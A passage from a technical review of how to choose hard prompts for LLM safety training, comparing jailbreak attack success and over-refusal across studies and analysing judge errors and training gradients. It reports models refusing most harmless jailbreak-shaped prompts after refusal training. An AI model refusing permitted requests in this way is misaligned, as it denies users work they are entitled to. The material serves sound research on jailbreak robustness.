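|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hardest half of the usable prompts | None |
| Random | Random half of the usable prompts | None |
| Control | None | An equal number of plain benign prompts |
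| Hard-Mixed | Same as Hard | An equal number of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts |
| Random-Mixed | Same as Random | Same as Hard-Mixed |

The Control condition shows the effect of the extra training when none of it concerns harm. In the mixed conditions, harmful and benign prompts alternate, and the harmful ones come in the same order as in the unmixed versions. Any difference between Hard and Hard-Mixed should therefore come from the added benign examples and the extra training steps that come with them.

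The targets for the benign prompts also came from the model itself. Self-Mined Hardness sampled four responses to each of 3,000 jailbreak-shaped benign prompts and kept a prompt if WildGuard labeled at least one response as something other than a refusal. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time. If those refusals had been random, almost no prompt would have been refused all four times, but about 9% were. The filter removed these prompts, which accounted for roughly half of all refusals, so the training data lacked the harmless prompts that the model most needed to learn to answer.

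Each model gave one response to each prompt in six test sets. Three sets measured attack success: the WildJailbreak test, the harmful jailbreaks in WildGuardMix, and ClearHarm, a collection of clearly harmful requests. The other three measured over-refusal. The tables show percentages, and lower is better in every column. Control appears twice because the mixed conditions involve twice as much training.

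Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Condition | WildJailbreak attacks | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused (WildJailbreak) | WildGuardMix attacks | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused (WildGuardMix) | ClearHarm attacks | Plain benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 3.2 | 20.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 28.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 32.0 |
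| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| Control, longer | 13.6 | 30.5 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 2.9 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 14.3 |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Condition | WildJailbreak attacks | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused (WildJailbreak) | WildGuardMix attacks | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused (WildGuardMix) | ClearHarm attacks | Plain benign refused |
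|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Control | 11.8 | 17.6 | 6.2 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Hard | 1.1 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Random | 0.9 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 43.5 |
| Control, longer | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 3.9 |
| Hard-Mixed | 3.4 | 66.2 | 1.8 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8 | 52.4 | 3.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 13.7 |

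### Training on harmful prompts alone

Training on about 1,200 prompts with no benign data was enough to cut WildJailbreak attack success to between 1% and 3%. However, the models also refused 74% to 94% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The control condition raised refusals on those prompts by at most 10 points, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples rather than the extra training.

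Refusals of ordinary requests also rose, from about 5% to between 32% and 55%. The WildTeaming model whose only safety data was harmful jailbreaks refused only 7.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it also trained on 300,000 general instruction examples, in nearly all of which the request was answered. In the Hard and Random conditions, every target was a safe response to a harmful prompt, usually a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data fairly well.

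Choosing hard prompts made little difference to WildJailbreak attack success. The rate was slightly lower for Hard than for Random on the 8B model (2.1% against 3.1%) and slightly higher on the 3B model (1.1% against 0.9%). With rates this close to zero, selection has little room to help.

In the Control run on the 3B model, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after training on only plain benign prompts, then rose to 15.7% as training continued. On ClearHarm, it rose from 8.0% to 16.6% over the same run. Some of the 3B model's improvement on WildJailbreak may therefore have nothing to do with harmful examples. The WildJailbreak score can also move by about four points between two stages of a training run that contains no safety data.

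### Mixing in jailbreak-shaped benign prompts

The models were reacting to the role plays and hypotheticals that jailbreaks use, so plain benign prompts would not have targeted the problem. When the training data includes benign prompts with the same framing, the framing no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model has to rely on the request itself.

Adding them helped only partly. On the 8B model, refusals on the WildJailbreak benign test fell from 83.8% to 49.0% with the hardest half and from 78.6% to 30.0% with the random half. The 3B model still refused more than half of these prompts in both mixed conditions. Attack success on WildJailbreak also rose by 2 to 6 points.

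*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reported a far more complete recovery, from 54.4% to 1.6%, with benign data added to the harmful data. A shortage of benign examples probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because even the model trained on the smallest WildTeaming mixture, with only about 500 jailbreak-shaped benign examples, refused just 8.8% of such prompts. That mixture also contained 150,000 general examples, which may have helped preserve the model's tendency to answer. WildTeaming also started from a base model, while the Llama models in this experiment already over-refused before the new training.

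Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed models' attack success rates stayed well below the starting model's on all three safety tests, but their figures for the 8B model on WildGuardMix do not support this. Attack success on that test was 3.2% before training, 2.9% for Hard-Mixed and 4.4% for Random-Mixed. On that test, Hard-Mixed was about as safe as the original model but refused two and a half times as many harmless prompts. The gains on WildJailbreak were real, but the test prompts were made in the same way as the training data.

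### The hardest half against a random half

Selecting hard prompts made a difference once benign data was mixed in. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate for the 8B model was 5.1% with Hard-Mixed and 7.9% with Random-Mixed. For the 3B model, the rates were 3.4% and 6.8%. With 2,000 test prompts, that is about 102 successful attacks instead of 158 for the 8B model, and 68 instead of 136 for the 3B model. These differences are larger than chance in the choice of test prompts would explain.

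The hardest half also produced more over-refusal. On the two sets of benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, Hard-Mixed refused 11 to 19 points more than Random-Mixed on the 8B model and 14 to 18 points more on the 3B model. Ranking by hardness may have mainly made the model more likely to refuse, rather than better at recognizing harm.

A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the gain. If each prompt were sent at random to one of the two models trained on random halves, in proportions that match Hard-Mixed's refusal rate on the WildJailbreak benign test, attack success would be about 6.0% on the 8B model and 4.7% on the 3B model. Hard-Mixed's rates are 5.1% and 3.4%. Roughly two thirds of its apparent advantage therefore disappears, and the remainder on the 8B model could be due to chance. The same calculation on WildGuardMix leaves an advantage of 0.3 points on the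 8B model and 0.2 on the 3B model.

Self-Mined Hardness suggests that the random half taught finer distinctions because it included easier jailbreaks. Another possible explanation is that each hard example pushes the model more strongly toward refusing. The model rarely gives the safe response to a hard prompt, so training on that response produces a higher loss and changes the weights more. If this is right, adding more benign prompts to Hard-Mixed might reduce its refusals, though it might also lose its lead in resisting attacks. The experiment tested only a 1:1 ratio.

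### What equal halves can show

Hard and Random contain the same number of prompts, drawn from the same pool, with safe targets chosen in the same way. This is close to the narrow design needed to test whether hard prompts in particular help, and few studies of safety data come as close.

Self-Mined Hardness does not show whether a small dataset can match a large one, because it reports no results for a model trained on the whole usable pool or on all of WildJailbreak.

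Hard and Random also differed in the order of their prompts. Hard was sorted with the hardest prompts first, while Random was shuffled. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, declined during training, so the model saw the hardest prompts in Hard when the changes were largest. Training again on the hardest half in shuffled order would separate the effect of order from that of selection.

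Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and the paper lists a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much of a three-point gap is luck. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained on each of their datasets with three seeds, and the ranking of two datasets depended on a single run. One gained an average of 0.9 points across all three seeds, less than the other's 1.4, but its average was 2.3 without its worst run. The gap on WildJailbreak appeared in two models, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but two runs per condition are very few.

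### How the ranking collects judge errors

As with the request for dating-app tips, a judge that keeps flagging safe responses can push a harmless prompt to the top of the list. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A pool holds 10,000 prompts, and the model truly fails every time on 100 of them. On 2% of the other 9,900, the judge wrongly labels every response harmful. That adds 198 prompts, so the always-failing set has 298 members, and about two thirds of them are mislabeled:

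share mislabeled = 198 / (100 + 198) = 66%

The judge is right about 98% of the prompts, but there are so few prompts on which the model truly always fails that the judge's mistakes outnumber them. In a random sample from the same pool, it would misjudge only about 2% of the prompts.

More rollouts remove only the judge's random errors. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of responses at random has practically no chance of doing so 64 times in a row, but an error caused by the prompt will repeat on each response. Disputed topics are one likely source of such repeated errors. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), people who labeled prompts and responses about Southeast Asian cultures disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe. A judge that treats such criticism as unsafe will flag every critical response, whether there are four or 64.

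In *Self-Mined Hardness*, only 5 of the 5,000 prompts always failed on the 8B model, so the judges' majority vote could have made such errors every time on at most 0.1% of prompts. The invented figure of 2% is far too high for that experiment. Dropping the always-failing prompts also removed the most extreme cases.

However, a prompt would stay in the training set if the judges wrongly flagged most but not all of the safe responses to it. Wrongly flagging nine in ten, for example, would give the prompt a harmful rate of 90%. Only 115 of the 8B model's usable prompts had a rate of 80% or more, and such errors on 1% of the original 5,000 prompts would account for 50 of them. The model would then learn to give its most cautious response to requests it had been right to answer. This could contribute to the extra over-refusal in Hard-Mixed, though Self-Mined Hardness does not test that possibility.

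Random errors affect the other end of the list. If the majority vote wrongly flagged one safe response in 400, about 450 prompts that never drew a harmful response from the 8B model would have entered the usable pool, mostly with one harmful label out of 64. More of these prompts would be in the random half than in the hardest half, which would make the random control weaker than it looks.

Judges also miss some harmful responses, and this error too affects the hardest prompts most. Suppose 90% of a model's responses to a prompt are truly harmful and the judge misses one in ten of those. Out of 100 rollouts, 10 are safe and 9 are harmful but judged safe, so a target picked at random from those 19 has nearly an even chance of being harmful. For a prompt with a true harmful rate of 10%, the chance is about 1%. The fall in attack success suggests that few harmful responses were used as targets,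 but the same three judges scored the tests and would probably miss the same kinds of response there.

### How reliable the judges are

Gupta and colleagues used three judges so that one judge's mistakes would not decide the label. How well this works depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

There is some good evidence that WildGuard's labels are accurate. In a check for *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a study of jailbreak defenses, a human annotator who had not seen WildGuard's labels agreed with 525 of 540 of them (97.2%). The sample mixed harmful and harmless prompts, and one person's judgment is a limited standard. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three people labeled each response in the judge's own test set and agreed only moderately on whether responses were harmful (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

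High overall agreement can also hide a high share of false alarms when harmful responses are rare. Mishra and colleagues tested two of the three judges on nearly 7,000 responses, of which 3.6% were harmful. By the study's labels, about half of the responses that WildGuard flagged were harmful, compared with only one in six for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard wrongly flagged roughly 2.7% of the safe responses, and Llama Guard 3 roughly 7.8%. The study counted a response as harmful if it went along with any malicious intent, including attempts to override a model's instructions, so some of the judges' apparent errors are differences of definition. The majority vote in *Self-Mined Hardness* must also have produced far fewer false alarms on at least half of its prompts, since it flagged none of the 64 responses to each of them.

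More worryingly, judges can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on more than 6,000 responses to plain and disguised attacks. On several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When three judges mislabeled a response, the fourth usually did too. Averaging their scores did not solve the problem.

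The paper's main finding, that judges do little better than a coin flip, applies only to responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. People labeled only those responses, which left out the many easy refusals. A hardness ranking selects responses in much the same way, because a prompt reaches the top only if judges keep flagging the model's responses. The judges' accuracy on flagged responses is therefore more relevant here than their overall accuracy.

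### The same problem in coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels in SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks in which a coding model tries to fix a bug and hidden tests judge whether it succeeded. They looked for tests that reject correct fixes, and counted an error only if they could write a reasonable alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it.

A 9-billion-parameter model first had eight tries at each task. In the main sample, 74% of the tasks it never solved had faulty tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Most of the tasks that looked hardest were impossible to solve reliably because their tests were faulty.

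The researchers gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at the tasks in the wider pool that it had never solved. Of the tasks it still never solved, 79% had faulty tests, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once. The extra attempts filtered out tasks that the model had failed only through bad luck, so a larger share of the remaining tasks had faulty tests.

Dropping all the never-solved tasks did not improve the models on average. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved stayed in the data and made up about a fifth of the cases it learned from. Removing or repairing the tasks that failed the audit raised scores on two outside tests by 2.4 and 2.7 points compared with the original data. Safety training differs in many ways, but this is a reason to doubt that dropping the 5 or 8 always-failing prompts was enough to clean up the hardest half.

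Some checks take less work. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral removed math problems when most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that contradicted the official one, because the official answer was then likely to be wrong. Open-ended responses to harmful requests have no single final answer to compare, so safety researchers would need people, or a judge built in a very different way, to read the suspicious cases. On the 8B model, only 120 of the 5,000 prompts had a harmful rate of 80% or more, including the 5 on which the model always failed, so one person could read a few responses to each in a day or two. *Self-Mined Hardness* does not describe such a check.

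## What easy, hard and always-failing prompts can teach

The argument for hard prompts is that a model learns more from a request it gets wrong than from one it already refuses. A toy example with two possible responses shows that this depends on the training method, and that the methods differ most on prompts the model always fails.

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose a model can respond to a harmful prompt in only two ways, one safe and one harmful. It gives each response a raw score, called a logit. If the safe response scores *a* and the harmful one *b*, the probability *q* of the safe response is:

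q = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The prompt's harmful rate is 1 − q. Each training step raises *a* in proportion to the gradient, so the gradient measures how strongly training on the prompt moves the model toward the safe response.

In supervised training, the loss is −log q. Its gradient with respect to *a* has size:

1 − q

The strength of a prompt's pull equals its harmful rate, so by this measure the hardest prompts teach the most. The strength is 0.02 for a prompt that fails 2% of the time and 1 for a prompt that always fails.

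In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the safe response itself before the grader can reward it. If a safe response earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, the expected reward is q, and the expected gradient is:

q(1 − q)

Each safe response still updates the model with a strength of 1 − q, but the model produces one only a fraction q of the time. The product, q(1 − q), reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely and is zero when q is 0 or 1.

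*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular training methods differ only in which function of q they maximize. Rejection sampling, which draws several responses and trains on the good ones, roughly maximizes log q, so it acts like supervised training as long as it finds a good response. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, approximately maximizes the arcsine of √q. In the toy model, this gives a gradient of √(q(1 − q)), which shrinks more slowly as q approaches 0 or 1 but still reaches zero.

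| Harmful rate | Supervised | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO with large groups | Chance that 8 rollouts include both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

At the same learning rate, plain reinforcement learning takes about 12 times as many steps as supervised training to cut a prompt's harmful rate from 98% to 50%, and GRPO takes nearly three times as many.

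The method in *Self-Mined Hardness* is close to rejection sampling. The 8B model's average harmful rate is roughly 38% on the hardest half of the prompts and 21% on a random half. From these rates, the toy model predicts that training on the hardest half would push the 8B model about 1.8 times as strongly toward safe responses as training on the random half. This fits the lower attack success and higher over-refusal after training on the hardest half.

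### A strong pull in the wrong direction

The toy model has only one thing to learn, so a larger gradient is always better. In a real model, the same weights handle every prompt, and a large gradient may teach the model something other than safety.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B a batch of four harmful prompts. They kept the prompts the same and calculated the gradient that different targets would produce in the model's final layer, without updating the model.

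| Target for the harmful prompts | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The same stock refusal for every prompt | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| The same arbitrary string for every prompt | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| The same explanatory refusal for every prompt | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| A natural response written for each prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The stock refusal pulled eight times as strongly as the tailored responses, and about as strongly as a string unrelated to safety. Yet the tailored responses trained safer models. The researchers compared nine kinds of target in three setups, each with a different model and safety dataset. In all three, the tailored responses led to the lowest rate of harmful outputs on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With Mistral 7B, the rate was 10.5%, compared with 15.4% to 35.9% for the other eight kinds.

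These gradients differed because of the wording of the targets, and the researchers note that the measurement cannot separate the effects of the text's length, its relevance to the prompt and how natural it is to the model. The result does not bear directly on hard prompts, but it does show that gradient size alone is poor evidence that an example is useful, so the case for hard prompts has to rest on experiments.

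### Groups of eight rollouts

GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the standard deviation. If every rollout earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the prompt teaches nothing on that step. For a prompt with harmful rate *h*, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and harmful responses is:

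1 − h⁸ − (1 − h)⁸

The last column of the first table shows how often each kind of prompt produces a useful group. A prompt with a harmful rate of 2% does so about one time in seven, so most of the computing used on it is wasted. A prompt with a rate of 50% almost always does, and an always-failing prompt never.

Before training, the Qwen team kept only prompts that gave mixed outcomes in eight rollouts. By the same formula, such a filter drops a prompt with a 10% harmful rate 43% of the time, even though that prompt could have produced useful groups later in training.

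The formula gives the same result for harmful rates of 10% and 90%, but training on the harder prompt is noisier. At a harmful rate of 90%, two thirds of the mixed groups contain only one safe response. GRPO gives that response a weight of about +2.6 and each of the seven harmful ones about −0.4. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out in its analysis of rare successes that the positive part of the update then depends on a single sample, so that sample's quirks are not averaged out. If the safe response opens with an odd phrase, the model learns the phrase along with the refusal.

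Judge errors also do more damage in such a group. Many of the responses labeled safe on a very hard prompt may be harmful, as with the safe targets in *Self-Mined Hardness*, and here each mislabeled response would get the largest positive weight in its group.

### Hard problems in mathematics

According to the calculations, prompts with a harmful rate near 50% are best, at least at the start of training. But Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that the hardest examples worked best, though on reasoning tasks rather than safety. They estimated how often each model solved each problem, then used GRPO to train it on the hardest, the easiest, the middle or a random tenth of the problems.

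On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points, depending on the model. Training on a random tenth raised it by 29 to 36 points, and training on the easiest tenth by only 3 to 15. The researchers attribute the difference to groups that contain both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-4B, such groups appeared in 34% of training steps on the hardest problems and 4% on the easiest.

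This can be reconciled with the toy model because a problem's difficulty changes during training. As the language model improves, a problem that it initially fails 90% of the time passes through a 50% failure rate, and its groups become more informative as it approaches that point. A problem that it initially fails 10% of the time only moves closer to 0%, where nothing is left to learn.

Many of the hardest problems must have been solvable, because the screening gave the model only five tries at each GSM8K problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has about a one in six chance of failing all five tries.

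This suggests that reinforcement learning for safety should favor prompts on which the model fails often but not always. The evidence is indirect, and the advantage over a random tenth of the prompts on GSM8K was only 1 to 5 points. Math answers can also be checked exactly, whereas ranking prompts by how often they produce harmful responses depends on judges whose mistakes are concentrated among the hardest prompts.

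### Where a safe answer can come from

An always-failing prompt has the largest gradient in supervised training but none in reinforcement learning. Supervised training can use that gradient only if a safe answer comes from outside the model, because the model never produces one. Davis and Recht conclude more generally that no version of the algorithm can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can supply a correct answer.

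A prompt that failed 64 times out of 64 may still draw a safe response 1% of the time, so it should be sampled more before looking elsewhere. At that rate, 300 more rollouts would have a 95% chance of including at least one safe response. For the five prompts that always failed on the 8B model in *Self-Mined Hardness*, that means 1,500 rollouts, compared with the 320,000 the study had already drawn. Someone would have to read the responses labeled safe, because at such low rates they could easily be the judge's mistakes.

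Training on other prompts may also teach a model to handle the ones it always fails. Most models can already refuse requests, and a model that learns to refuse one kind of disguised request often refuses related ones. A researcher could set the always-failing prompts aside, train on the rest and then sample responses to the prompts set aside.

If a prompt still always fails, there are several ways to handle it.

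**A person can write the answer.** This is slow, but it is the only option that reliably catches a prompt that should not be in the set. Someone writing a refusal to a request for dating-app tips will notice that the request is harmless. Writing answers to five or eight prompts costs little, but answering thousands brings back the expense that limited human red-teaming.

A stronger model can write answers to any number of prompts, but they may not sound like the model being trained. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) says that outside responses can provide strong supervision but may shift the model away from its usual way of responding.

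*ThinkSafe* gives a formula for that shift. It measures how far a set of safe targets is from the model's original behavior using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *q* is the share of the model's own responses that pass the safety filter, then:

distance from the original model = −log q + distance from the model's own safe responses

The first term is unavoidable, because any safe target requires the model to stop giving harmful responses. It is 0.7 for a prompt that fails half the time and 3.9 for one that fails 98% of the time. The second term is the extra distance added by using someone else's wording, and it is zero if the targets are a fair sample of the model's own safe responses. An always-failing prompt has no safe responses to sample, so the formula does not apply. The distance also measures only how much the model changes,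 and a smaller change does not guarantee a better model.

*ThinkSafe* adds an instruction to refuse, lets the model answer, and then trains it on those responses with the instruction removed. This assumes that a model that complies with a harmful request can often still identify it as harmful. The method provides one sentence of outside help instead of a full answer.

*ThinkSafe* used the same prompts as SafeChain, an earlier dataset with responses from a larger model. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful responses to 36.1% of the requests in StrongReject, a standard test set. The rate was 57.5% after training on SafeChain and 9.6% after training with *ThinkSafe*. The average score on reasoning tests was 64.9% before training, 60.9% with SafeChain and 64.4% with *ThinkSafe*. Over-refusal stayed at or below 2% in each case. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from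 who wrote the responses, because the refusal instruction also changed their content.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Erichson and Dong, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The teacher sees added safety guidance, while the model under training responds without it. The teacher gives feedback on every token, so training does not have to wait for a complete safe response. With the same data, this method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than either an external teacher or a fixed set of self-written responses, and the smallest models gained the most.

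**Rewriting a stronger model's answer.** For the prompts they dropped, Gupta and colleagues propose, but did not test, having a stronger model write a safe answer, the target model reword it, and the same judges filter the result. This should reduce the mismatch in style, but reusing the judges is a weakness. If a harmless prompt is in the set because the judges flag every useful response to it, they will also reject a useful answer from the stronger model. They are more likely to pass a refusal, which would teach the target model to refuse a harmless request.

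One option is to drop prompts that always fail. *Self-Mined Hardness* did this and lost very little data, because almost none of its prompts always failed. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues do the same when they build preference data, skipping any prompt for which no sampled response is safe enough. Dropping prompts is harder to justify for a model with little safety training, which may always fail on a large share of the pool, including some of the most dangerous requests.

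If only a handful of prompts always fail, it makes sense to read them, discard the mislabeled ones and write answers to the rest. If many do, adding an instruction looks like the best first step, followed by using a stronger model for the prompts that still fail. None of these studies compares the options on always-failing prompts alone, so this ranking is a judgment based on related evidence.

### Moderately difficult prompts in SAVeR²

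In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a full training method around prompts of medium difficulty. They worked with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, including three small versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Before reinforcement learning, the method briefly trains the model with supervision on 100 harmful prompts, using reasoning and refusals written by a stronger model. On the 1.5B model, the average reward after 20 steps of reinforcement learning was 0.75 with this warm-up and 0.42 without it. After 100 steps, the gap had narrowed, with average rewards of 0.89 and 0.72.

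Sun and colleagues then sample several responses to each prompt in a large pool and have GPT-4o grade them. The grader gives four scores, for whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. The prompt's difficulty is:

difficulty = 1 − average combined reward

This differs from the harmful rate because a safe but unhelpful refusal also counts as a partial failure. It also lets reinforcement learning use some prompts for which every response is harmful. If some of those responses at least recognize the risk, they get a higher reward, and the group still produces a gradient. A grader that only labels responses safe or harmful would give them all the same reward, so the group would produce no gradient.

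The selection has two steps. The researchers discard the easiest 10% of each pool, then sample from the rest with a probability that depends on each prompt's difficulty *d*:

weight = exp(−(d − d*)² / 2s²)

Here *d** is the mean difficulty of the remaining prompts and *s* is their standard deviation. A prompt at the mean has a weight of 1, one that is one standard deviation away has a weight of 0.61, and one that is two away has a weight of 0.14. The selection can still include very hard prompts, and Sun and colleagues consider a small share of them essential for stable training. The small models trained on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 selected examples respectively.

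The weighting in *SAVeR²* only mildly favors prompts near the target difficulty, although the paper describes the selected sets as sharply peaked there. If the difficulties in a large pool follow a bell curve, this weighting reduces their spread by only about 30%. Apart from missing the easiest tenth of prompts, the selected set would look a lot like a random one.

Training reduced the attack success rate on 250 WildJailbreak prompts from 44.0% to 2.0% for the 1.5B model, from 46.8% to 1.6% for the 7B model and from 44.0% to zero for the 14B model. The models largely kept their general abilities. The 7B model, for example, averaged 64.8% on tests of math, coding and knowledge, down from 65.5% before training. This may be partly because the training method compares the safety gradient with the gradient from reasoning tasks and removes any part of the safety update that would work against reasoning.

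Over-refusal is a bigger problem than those results suggest. The headline safety scores for the 7B model match those of a version trained without benign prompts that resemble harmful ones:

| 7B model | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 4.7% |
| Without the benign prompts | 1.6% | 47.7% |
| With the benign prompts | 4.4% | 22.3% |

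The model with the best attack success rate is therefore not the one with the better over-refusal rate. As in *Self-Mined Hardness*, adding benign prompts reversed only part of the increase in over-refusal. The model trained with them still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it did before training.

The evidence for the selection method is thin. Sun and colleagues plot the reward during training on selected and on random data, and report that training on random data never converged. They do not give attack success or over-refusal for the model trained on random data. If the curves show rewards on the training prompts, as such curves usually do, the two models were also scored on different prompts. It is surprising that such a mild selection decides whether training works at all, and repeated runs would help rule out bad luck.

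The tests of the reward design are more informative because they report final scores. Removing the reward for avoiding harmful content raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the 7B model from 1.6% to 33.6%. Removing the reward for identifying the risk raised it to 10.4%, and removing the reward for consistency raised it to 6.8%. Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker grader, Qwen2.5-7B, raised it only to 3.0%. The choice of rewards clearly mattered, but the importance of choosing moderately difficult prompts remains largely untested.

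### When difficult examples do harm

*SAVeR²* drops the easiest examples. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment: The Hidden Risks of Difficult Examples* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the most difficult ones instead. It studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

DPO calculates a margin *m*, which grows as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where σ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. Each pair then pulls on the model in proportion to:

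1 − σ(m)

This has the same form as the supervised gradient in the toy model. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly produce the largest gradients, so they would also be the most valuable if a large gradient meant useful learning.

To measure difficulty, Gao and colleagues split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair, calling the result its validation loss. Pairs with a high validation loss count as difficult. The ranking closely matched the order in which models learned the pairs during training, and that order was much the same across different models and random seeds.

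They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on two preference datasets. The main one was UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. They compared training on all the data in random order, all of it from easy to difficult, and only the easiest half. They used a reward model to measure how often the trained models' responses beat GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 test prompts.

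On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult examples lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. When the models trained on examples in order from easy to difficult, performance rose at first, then declined once they reached the difficult ones. Training on the easy half worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult examples.

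### The capacity argument

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult examples exceed what the model can learn. Their best evidence comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes trained on the smaller dataset. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. The larger models benefited from more of the difficult examples, which they should not have done if those examples were simply bad.

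They also tested other explanations for the decline. Lowering or raising the learning rate did not prevent it, and neither did mixing random examples into every batch so that no batch contained only hard ones. To check for wrong labels, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs, but this did not help.

The label test is weaker than it looks because swapping every pair helps only if most of the labels are wrong. If a quarter were wrong, swapping would correct those but make the other three quarters wrong. Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that mislabeling is common among the pairs with the highest loss. They show the top three and describe two as incorrectly labeled. In one of these, the prompt asks the model to punctuate a phrase. The preferred response does so and then rambles about the scenery, while the rejected response only adds the punctuation.

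In a second check, swapping only the labels that a reward model flagged as wrong raised the win rate slightly. The small gain suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation, though the reward model may have missed many of them. Capacity and mislabeling could both contribute, with capacity mattering more for moderately difficult pairs and mislabeling more for the most difficult ones.

The remedy, Selective DPO, ranks the examples by validation loss, keeps the easiest half and trains on them from easiest to hardest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general responses, it raised the win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama. The gains were smaller but still large when adjusted for response length, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The researchers decided what share of the data to keep after seeing results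 on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Leaving out difficult examples also hurt performance in math. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K was 30.4% after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but many of the discarded examples involved math. Keeping 60% of the data instead of half raised accuracy to 28.6%. A safety team that dropped its most difficult examples could likewise lose coverage of a particular kind of attack without noticing it in the average score.

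### Two meanings of difficulty

These findings do not directly contradict the case for hard prompts in safety training, because the harmful rate measures how a model behaves before training, while validation loss measures what it still gets wrong after training on similar examples.

A prompt can be hard as measured by harmful rate but easy as measured by validation loss. Suppose a model always answers harmful requests wrapped in a certain role play, and training on a few of them teaches it to refuse the rest. Each of those prompts has a harmful rate of 100%, but its validation loss would be low. Refusals do spread this readily. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a model trained on a stock refusal learned to repeat it almost perfectly within about 100 steps, on both unseen harmful prompts and those in the training data.

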